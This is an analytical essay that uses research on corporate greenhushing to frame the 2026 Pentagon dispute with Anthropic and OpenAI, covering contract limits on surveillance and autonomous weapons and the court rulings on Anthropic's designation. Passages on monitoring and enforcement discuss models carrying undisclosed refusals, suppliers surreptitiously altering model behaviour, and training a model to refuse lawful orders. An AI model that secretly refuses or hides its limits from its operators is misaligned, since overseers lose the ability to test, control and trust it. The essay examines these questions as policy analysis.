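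They placed 13% of the companies in a retreating group and 40% in a holding pattern, with unchanged programmes and muted language. Another 13% reaffirmed their commitments, and 32% were publicly expanding them. The 85% is the sum of the last three groups. The press account therefore makes silence look more common than it was, because at most 40% of the companies were greenhushing, while 45% were publicly reaffirming or expanding their commitments.

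Even that 40% is uncertain, because Cooper and Hawkins could not distinguish a company that had stopped work on its climate programme without telling anyone from one that was quietly continuing. Totals were similar in a second round, up to January 2026, but 47% of companies had changed groups, so a company's public position in one year was a poor guide to its position in the next.

Other surveys rely on companies' own answers. EcoVadis, which sells sustainability ratings, surveyed 400 executives at US corporations. According to ESG Dive, 31% said their companies were investing more in sustainability but promoting it less, and another 8% said they were investing without talking about it publicly. Executives can report work that outsiders cannot see, but they also have a reason to say it is continuing even if it isn't.

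South Pole, a climate consultancy that sells carbon credits, found that about a quarter of more than 1,400 companies kept quiet about their climate targets. The greenest companies were the most likely to do so. Grist reports that 88% of companies in environmental services were saying less about their targets, although 93% considered themselves on track. In *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing*, NewClimate Institute objects that nobody independently checked the companies' answers. Its own reviews of more than 70 corporate climate strategies found companies withdrawing claims they could not support, but none retreating from clear, well-supported communication. Danone, for instance, stopped calling its Evian water carbon neutral and published a target for cutting methane from milk production.

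### Three fears that produce the same silence

Companies that publicise less than they do may fear politicians, courts or customers. A communications employee at a large US company refused to let Trellis write about the company's electric vehicles, saying, "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." In July 2025 Florida's attorney general subpoenaed two nonprofits that help companies set and report climate targets, and accused them of belonging to a "climate cartel".

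Other companies worry about being sued for greenwashing. A German court ruled in 2025 that advertisements calling the Apple Watch "CO2 neutral" were misleading, and the meat companies Tyson and JBS settled complaints by agreeing to tone down or drop their "net zero" claims. The managers whom Nieto-Garcia and colleagues interviewed worried more about their reputation. They feared being accused of greenwashing and doubted how well their own practices worked. IHRB's *'Green hush' risks just transition momentum when it's needed most* (2025) suggests that political attacks matter more in the US and lawsuits more in Europe. The Peak District owners worried instead that customers would think less of a greener service.

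Each of these motives should lead a company to remove different information. If it fears a lawsuit, it should drop only the claims it cannot support. If it fears politicians, it has reason to remove accurate figures too, at least where those politicians will see them. If it fears that customers will infer lower quality, it can keep the information off the packaging and still tell auditors and investors everything. An AI lab that deletes a promise that its model will "never" assist surveillance may fear a false-advertising claim. Deleting a precise and accurate list of blocked uses would be better evidence that it feared the government.

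Firms sometimes publicise less because their commitments are no longer news, rather than out of fear. Jason Jay of MIT told the World Economic Forum (2022) that the first company to adopt a net-zero target gets press coverage, but nobody cares about the 347th. AI safety frameworks may also become too routine to attract attention.

CMCC's *The more companies lobby, the less they say about the environment* reports that US companies that spend more on lobbying tend to disclose less about their environmental and social performance. This is a correlation, and companies with more to hide may also lobby more. Still, it counts against the idea that labs with powerful allies will be the most open about their limits.

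### Whether words fell faster than practice

Since 2021, US state legislators have introduced 482 bills and resolutions against ESG, the practice of considering environmental, social and governance factors in business and investment. Twenty-one states have enacted 52 of them, according to a count in ESG Dive. *The ESG Backlash and the Demand for ESG Mutual Funds* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of these measures will have little or no effect on ESG investing, and Columbia Law School's *AG Investigations and Copycat Anti-ESG Legislation Proliferate Despite Losses in Court* (2026) reports that such laws have largely failed when challenged. State attorneys general still open investigations, apparently to intimidate companies. If companies have gone quiet anyway, the prospect of hostile attention may be enough to explain their silence.

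Companies began to talk less about the environment before they changed their formal documents. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Talk on S&P 500 Earnings Calls Drops by Three-Quarters* (2025) reports that mentions of environmental terms in calls between large US companies and their investors were 76% lower in early 2025 than three years before. The decline therefore began well before President Trump returned to office, around the time that states started to pass anti-ESG laws, but inflation and higher interest rates had also given executives other things to discuss. *ESG Shifting Tides*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that mentions of "sustainability" in the documents large companies send shareholders before votes peaked in 2024 and first fell in 2025. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies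 publishing sustainability reports fell by 6.8 percentage points, the first drop in its four years of tracking.

Climate targets held up better. Jones reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. In a Trellis survey of more than 500 sustainability professionals, 57% of companies with public targets had kept them, 24% had strengthened them and 16% had weakened or dropped them. Mandatory annual reports also showed some growth in activity. Serafeim and Lu (2026) found that 49.6% of US companies in climate-relevant industries described work on climate solutions in their reports for 2023, up from 45% the year before.

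Companies therefore cut back on talking about the environment faster than they cut their targets. But a target is also a statement, and a company can keep one for years while doing little to meet it. Word counts can mislead in the other direction, because a company that replaces "ESG" with "resilience" seems to be saying less when it has only changed its vocabulary.

Exits from climate alliances raise the same difficulty. Many banks have left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance since December 2024. Officials had attacked such alliances as breaches of antitrust law, so a bank could reduce its legal exposure by leaving, even if it did not change its lending. One US bank in Cooper's data left a coalition but kept its climate programme intact. HSBC, however, postponed its net-zero target from 2030 to 2050, according to Verdantix's *Net Zero Rollback Tracker*.

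Diversity programmes fared worse than climate programmes, sometimes at the same company. Cooper has published the coding for 15 of the 75 companies. Five of the 15 were American companies with diversity programmes. Three of those five had reduced or eliminated their diversity programmes, and two of the three had expanded their climate programmes. None of the five had reduced its climate programme. None of the nine European companies had cut its diversity programme. In GlobeScan's *Companies Are Making Hard Choices on Sustainability Commitments* (2026), sustainability professionals also named diversity most often as the commitment at risk.

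Fifteen companies are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits the distinction between punishing companies for publicising a commitment and punishing them for having it. The administration treated many diversity programmes as illegal discrimination, so a company that kept one quietly still faced legal risk, while a quiet climate programme carried much less. Annual reports alone would not show whether a company that replaced "diversity" with "belonging" had changed a label or ended a hiring programme.

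### Real retreat and the price of silence

Some companies have done less. The Daily Climate's *Corporate climate promises are collapsing as companies retreat from green goals* names Coca-Cola, BP and FedEx among those that dropped or weakened climate commitments. Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* (2026) reports that several companies cut emissions more slowly than expected in 2025, and that companies were postponing targets because government policy did not match net-zero expectations.

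Sun, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers*, connect part of the retreat to the laws. States adopted anti-ESG rules for public pension funds at different times. The study compared companies with more of these funds among their shareholders to companies with fewer, before and after the rules were adopted. ESG performance fell at the more exposed companies by 2.5–3% of a standard deviation, which would move an average company down about one place in a ranking of a hundred. The effect is small, but it reached companies in other states through their shareholders, which suggests that a government can change what firms do without regulating them directly.

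Companies that stop talking about their commitments might also retreat from them. Alison Taylor, a business school professor at New York University, told Trellis that it is very hard to build momentum inside a company that doesn't set and communicate an ambition. Similarly, engineers at an AI lab may find it harder to defend an expensive safeguard that the company never mentions. Rivals also feel less pressure when a competitor goes quiet. To test whether silence leads to retreat, researchers would have to check whether companies that went quiet were later more likely to weaken their targets than similar companies that kept talking.

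It is uncertain whether limited disclosure costs companies money. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites research suggesting that it can reduce a company's market value or profits, but the share-price studies that Kim and Lyon cite found that announcing green measures lowered share prices. Both can be true if some investors want the measures and others see them as waste.

### No fuel records for safety commitments

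Kim and Lyon could detect understatement because the utilities reported to two government offices for different purposes, and false figures in one of the reports carried penalties. Burning a given amount of coal releases a known amount of carbon, so they could calculate each utility's actual emissions from its fuel records. AI labs keep no comparable record for most of their safety commitments. For example, a limit on mass surveillance does not correspond to any known amount of computing power or staff time.

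Outsiders can measure some commitments, for example by counting how often a public model refuses requests. But a refusal rate depends on which requests the testers choose, whereas emissions can be measured in tonnes. A model might refuse every blunt request to track a political opponent and still help an analyst who splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Two honest testers who chose different requests could therefore disagree about whether the lab had kept its commitment.

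The Peak District method would be easier to copy. An auditor could list a lab's working safeguards and count how many appear in its public documents. This count would give a spam filter the same weight as a block on domestic surveillance, just as Font and colleagues counted bulk-bought cleaning products alongside climate measures. The auditor would therefore also have to judge which omissions mattered and, for military uses, would need access to classified systems.

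## How the Pentagon treated Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic sued over being designated a supply chain risk, and the government had to file emails and memoranda that normally stay private. OpenAI published excerpts from its own contract. These documents let readers compare what the two labs refused to allow, what they could do about a breach, and how the Department of War responded to each lab.

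### From the first contract to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for nearly two years officials did not treat these restrictions as a security problem. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

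In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". They were then discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for military and civilian staff. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

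On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) turned its request into a rule for all vendors. Its new AI strategy called for models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The rule did not mention Anthropic. The strategy also made delivery of vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for future purchases.

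By then, both sides were arguing in public. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised in a speech at SpaceX that the department's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and repeated the argument in a newspaper interview.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential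 to security.

### The orders and the designation

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Shortly after, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a military supplier of aircraft parts from using Claude even for payroll. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that the law let him restrict the use of Claude only on the department's own contracts, and that the company would sue.

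OpenAI announced its agreement that evening. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier publicly supported Anthropic's position and now said that OpenAI's deal contained the same two limits. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had started negotiating only two days before it signed, and that Altman later admitted this was too fast.

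Over the following week, the department finalised Anthropic's punishment while still negotiating with the company. On 2 March, OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance it had worked out with the department. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation is dated the same day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here", and Anthropic received the designation letter that day. On 5 March, the department confirmed the designation to the press, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

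The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to their contracts with the department. Hegseth had used two separate laws, and Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received one of the written determinations only on 19 March. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that challenges under the second law go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

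### What each contract forbade

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | 27 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
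| Other lawful uses | Anthropic was willing to allow them | Allowed, but the department's intelligence agencies need a new agreement |
| Technical safeguards | Trained behaviour, and a monitor that cannot block requests | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates in the cloud |
| Lab's staff | Supply models and respond to feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances assist the department |
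| Remedy for a breach | Anthropic can withhold new models but cannot switch off deployed ones | OpenAI says it could terminate the contract |

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons depended less on government rules than OpenAI's did. If the department changed its policy to let a swarm of drones choose and attack targets without human approval, and no statute prevented this, Anthropic's terms would still forbid using Claude to control the swarm. OpenAI's clause would not forbid this use of its models, because it applies only where some rule requires human control. OpenAI's contract also cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but the quoted requirement is rigorous testing, which a system could pass and then operate without human control.

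OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment would prevent some uses, such as a drone that must keep operating after it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could still direct weapons over a network. According to thezvi, Anthropic saw little value in the restriction because it expected any such use to run in the cloud anyway.

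The wording on surveillance is harder to compare. In his refusal, Amodei said the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's original clause did little to prevent this because it forbade only monitoring that was inconsistent with existing law. The March amendment records the department's understanding that the contract prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

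Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, thought that the amendment went beyond current law if the department applied it in good faith. But he also imagined how a hostile government lawyer might evade it. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased data is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuous activity, so the department might still be free to run a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The lawyer could also exploit the phrase "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

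Anthropic's limit was open to dispute as well, since "mass surveillance" has no standard definition in American law. The negotiations over a new contract depended on such details. The department wanted to promise to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered that phrase a loophole. For example, the department could decide that an override was inappropriate because an enemy might use it, and then remove it without breaking the promise.

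According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to let the department use Claude on material collected under FISA, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. The department would compromise on other wording but insisted on that analysis. If this is right, the department refused Anthropic a restriction on bulk data in late February and accepted a similar one from OpenAI within days. This would be the best evidence in the contracts of uneven treatment. But the account relies partly on private sources, and Amodei described the talks differently, saying in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the department's offers had conceded nothing meaningful.

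### Who could enforce the limits

OpenAI's written limits were weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI had more means of enforcing them. According to the court, the department's version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic could not see, and the monitoring system could not block requests. Thezvi describes stronger safeguards, including filters that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries, but the court relied on evidence that the government did not dispute. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out unless the model refused or somebody told the company.

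OpenAI says that it can independently verify whether the department respects its limits, and that it will not supply models without safeguards. It also criticised other labs for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court record largely supports that criticism for Anthropic's two limits.

If the department broke Anthropic's terms, the company could refuse to supply another model, but the existing one would keep running on the department's systems. OpenAI serves its models from the cloud, so it could in principle end the department's access by terminating the contract. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable its technology during an operation, but OpenAI was probably closer to having that power.

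It is unclear whether OpenAI may use its filters to refuse lawful requests. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon believed that a lab which accepted "all lawful uses" could no longer deliberately build its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, which would explain why they fought so hard over the phrase. OpenAI seems to have believed that it could design its filters as it liked and that the Pentagon would accept their refusals. Altman said both that OpenAI should not decide what the law allows and that it would refuse unconstitutional orders. Thezvi concludes that the agreement depends mainly on trust between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

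### What the other labs accepted

DW reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all received Pentagon work in 2025. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* says that Hegseth announced during a visit to SpaceX in January 2026 that xAI's model Grok would join both classified and unclassified networks. By 24 February, Anthropic was the only one of these labs not supplying the department's new internal network, according to AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026).

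Two days later, *Anthropic refuses Pentagon’s new terms* reported that xAI and OpenAI had already agreed to the department's new terms. For OpenAI, this probably refers to an earlier agreement for unclassified work, since the company was still negotiating its classified contract. By early March, both companies had signed contracts for classified use, but their models were not ready, and Claude was still the only large language model running on classified networks.

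These reports show that xAI accepted the department's terms before Anthropic was punished, but not whether xAI gave anything up. If xAI never wanted to limit lawful military use, its acceptance isn't evidence of pressure. Google's place on the internal network is even less informative, because a lab might accept broad terms for office work and still object to its AI controlling weapons.

### Why the department might have treated them differently

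One explanation is that the two labs had the same limits and the government punished only one. OpenAI encouraged this view by saying it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The government let OpenAI announce a limit on mass surveillance of Americans, so it could hardly have objected to the principle.

But the published contract from 27 February better fits a second explanation, that the two companies' limits differed. Anthropic described its restrictions as two exceptions to "the lawful use" of Claude. OpenAI said the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so forbidding it required no exception. The day after the deal, Kahn suggested that OpenAI's contract might only restate current law and military policy. The March amendment narrowed the difference on surveillance, if Carson's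 good-faith reading is correct, but did not change the weapons clause.

The difference in terms can explain why the department bought from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. It is a weaker explanation for why the president banned Anthropic from civilian agencies, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company at all. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally end the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

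The penalty may therefore have had more to do with tone and politics. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He promised to replace Anthropic with a "more patriotic" service. OpenAI also announced its red lines and publicly disagreed with the designation, but the government did not punish it. A lab could evidently state a limit in public without being penalised, at least if it had accepted the department's wording and said it wanted to calm the dispute.

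In a message to staff on 27 February, Amodei blamed the department's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support President Trump, and dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". After the message leaked on 4 March, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The message is weak evidence of the government's motives, and the leak cannot have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before.

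Anthropic may have lost the contract because it wanted limits beyond those in the law, and received the much wider ban because it refused publicly and officials saw it as a political opponent. Together, these explanations fit the chronology better than either does alone.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The government argued that commanders cannot rely on a tool its supplier may withhold, an objection that does not assume Anthropic was malicious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession. But a commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to call, and it would be strange for carrying out a lawful order to depend on an executive answering the phone.

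Unclear limits make the problem worse. Suppose intelligence analysts want to search the travel records of 50,000 Americans to find a foreign agent, and government lawyers approve the search. Whether this is mass surveillance is a matter of judgement. Under its terms, Anthropic could dispute the department's interpretation even if the search was legal.

A supplier could also add limits once the military relied on its product, and it could demand more as the product became more useful. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In March the department had no other language model running on its classified networks, so it could not quickly replace Claude.

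The department cannot fully check a model for hidden refusals either. Its testers can try thousands of prompts, but a model may behave differently on one they did not try. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Swingle argued Anthropic's software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". The department also wants every new model within 30 days of its release, so it must repeat its tests often and quickly. A supplier that considers some lawful orders wrong has a reason to train its next model to refuse them.

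Some supporters of the designation also appeal to democratic accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it. But he thinks it should not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that it had no such veto. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the company could not change its models without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operations. Amodei likewise distinguished ruling out two broad kinds of use in advance from taking part in operational decisions. The company said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission. As for opacity, every lab's models are hard to inspect, including those of the suppliers that would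 replace Anthropic.

The government's argument is strongest against exceptions that need approval during an operation and against undisclosed refusals. It is weaker against Anthropic's two limits, which the department had known about since 2024, and it is a better reason for choosing another supplier than for banning a company from unrelated work. It also applies to OpenAI's filters, which could automatically block a lawful request. The government could reply that OpenAI had accepted that the law sets the limits and could be held to that, whereas Anthropic had rejected the principle.

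A lab that responded by hiding its limits would create the risk that Swingle described. Officials who discovered the hidden limits would have more reason to distrust the lab than they had to distrust Anthropic, which had told them what it would not allow.

### What two firms cannot show

Anthropic wanted limits beyond the law, publicly refused an ultimatum, and had a poor relationship with the administration. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, presented its deal as a way to calm the dispute, and had better relations with officials. Because the two labs differed in all these ways at once, comparing their outcomes cannot show which difference mattered. It would help to know how the Pentagon treated a lab that privately insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, or one that accepted every lawful use but harshly criticised the administration.

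Another difference is that Anthropic was defending terms in an existing contract for a model the military already used, while OpenAI was offering a new service. The department may have cared more about a restriction on a tool it depended on. It may also have needed OpenAI more once it had decided to remove Claude, which would have improved OpenAI's bargaining position when it asked for the March amendment.

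The two cases are not independent, because OpenAI negotiated its classified contract after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic and signed it on the day he carried out the threat. OpenAI may have tied the weapons limit to existing rules in response to the threat, or it may have preferred that approach all along because it trusted its filters more than contract terms. A draft that OpenAI wrote before 24 February could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could not ask Anthropic what the department had rejected, because it believed that antitrust law prevented the two companies from comparing terms.

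## Court findings on what Anthropic was punished for

Court rulings address more directly whether the government punished Anthropic for having limits or for talking about them, which a comparison with OpenAI does not reveal. The government had to give judges its reasons and defend them. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges found that the department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term.

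Lin's finding implies a penalty for publicity, while the appeals court's finding implies a penalty for independence. In the earlier numerical example, the penalty for publicity led the lab to keep quiet about its limit, and the penalty for independence led it to tie its limit to the law.

### Two laws and two sets of actions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The second law, from 2018, is worded more broadly.

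| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Possible result | Spying on the system, or denying, disrupting or degrading its function | Spying on the product, or denying, disrupting or manipulating its function |
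| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered President Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under the 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under the 2018 law. Both courts could be right if the narrow exclusion and the wider ban had different causes. But Hegseth made both formal determinations on 3 March, and in both cases the department relied mainly on a memorandum by its negotiator, Emil Michael.

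### Why Lin found retaliation

In a retaliation case, the company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Suppose a city revokes a food truck's permit after the owner criticises the mayor and fails a hygiene inspection. To win, the city must prove that it would have revoked the permit for the failed inspection alone, not just that it could have.

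Lin began with the two years in which the department had accepted Anthropic's limits and praised its product. The private negotiations stayed respectful, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the press had reported on the dispute. But the department changed its policy in January, when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for all vendors, so it could have come to object to limits it used to accept.

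Michael's memorandum describes how, in his view, Anthropic went from a "potentially manageable" negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the department more than the law does.
- It asked for a role in approving operations.
- It used the talks for public relations and became hostile in the press.
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

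Lin concluded that publicity was the main reason for punishing Anthropic. The memorandum shows that publicity counted against the company, but not that it counted most. Two of Michael's four reasons concern what Anthropic wanted in the contract, and he also wrote that its restrictive terms met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

Michael sent Anthropic his "very close here" email the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin doubted that he would have sent it to a company he believed might sabotage the military. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. This is strong evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that they were punishing speech, because a department that objected only to a contract term would also be willing to sign once it liked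 the wording.

The timing also doesn't show whether Anthropic was punished for criticising the department's demand or for refusing it. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei did both in a public statement.

Lin's best evidence is the form of the punishment, which went far beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Trump and Hegseth also announced the measures on social media before the department had written its justification. Lin thought this made sense only as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic, and she presumed it was meant to deter other AI companies and defence contractors.

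### Would a silent refusal have been safe?

The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only after the refusal.

Lin answered that the government had also said it feared Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model", whatever the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the term. This is not very convincing, since Hegseth's ultimatum had offered the company exactly that option.

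Her comparison of the private talks with the public dispute is more persuasive. Anthropic had been refusing in private since the autumn, but Hegseth did not threaten a designation until late February, amid extensive press coverage. Those months are the best evidence of how the department would have treated a refusal that stayed private. The evidence is imperfect because the department may have been running out of patience, and Hegseth's January order had given officials a deadline for changing contracts.

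The burden of proof also limits what other labs can learn from the ruling. Lin found only that the government had failed to prove it would have punished a silent refusal, not that silence would have protected Anthropic from punishment. She also stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so a lab that refuses politely and privately can still lose the contract.

### Why the D.C. Circuit found a contract dispute

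The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic would not accept a term the department considered essential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

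The courts disagree partly about what counts as speech. The D.C. Circuit contrasted Anthropic's refusal of the term with its support for more regulation of AI. Lin defined the speech more broadly, to include everything Anthropic had told the department and the public about its two limits and the reasons for them. A lab that tells a customer it will not support mass surveillance is both expressing an opinion and rejecting a contract term. If a court treats that statement as a negotiating position, the government can punish the lab for it without violating the right to free speech.

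The judges also disagreed about whether the government had to hear Anthropic before punishing it. Lin held that it did, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards because the department needed to act quickly. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Another lab in this position could therefore be excluded from military work for three months before it got an answer.

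### The meaning of "manipulate"

Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic objected that it has no kill switch for models already on the department's systems. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old models forever.

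There is a good practical argument for ignoring motives. If a model refuses a lawful request during an operation, the soldiers relying on it are in equal danger whether the supplier acted out of malice or conscience. Thayer similarly criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The wording of the law also supports the majority. Congress could have copied the 2010 definition in 2018, but it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

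Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit its meaning to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

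The majority's reading could cover a great deal of ordinary software. Suppose a company sells the army a mapping program that is licensed for 500 users and locks out the 501st. The company has designed its product to deny a function, though hardly anyone would call that a threat to national security. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the program was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority did not demand much on the second point in Anthropic's case, letting the department make "a clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used Claude.

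### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two courts described Claude's restrictions differently. The D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain actions, and that these restrictions have blocked government users more than once. Lin found that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual. She discussed refusals only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious.

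Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values and to refuse to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Such training can lead a model to refuse requests that no contract mentions. The two limits in dispute, however, were promises the customer made about how it would use the model.

Signing an "any lawful use" contract may not solve the problem for a lab, because the D.C. Circuit's definition depends on what happens to the product's function. If the lab's training still makes the model refuse some lawful requests, the department could treat that training as manipulation. OpenAI's filters could fall under the same definition. The majority's reading would therefore let a Secretary exclude one lab and keep another that also restricts its models, as long as he could justify the other findings the law requires. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the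 case, complains that the decision leaves contractors less sure what counts as a risk.

The courts also drew different conclusions from an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit counted the question among the reasons the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object. If a question can count as evidence of a security risk, labs have a reason to stop asking how the military uses their models. They would then be less likely to discover that a customer had crossed one of their limits.

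### Whether openness protects a lab

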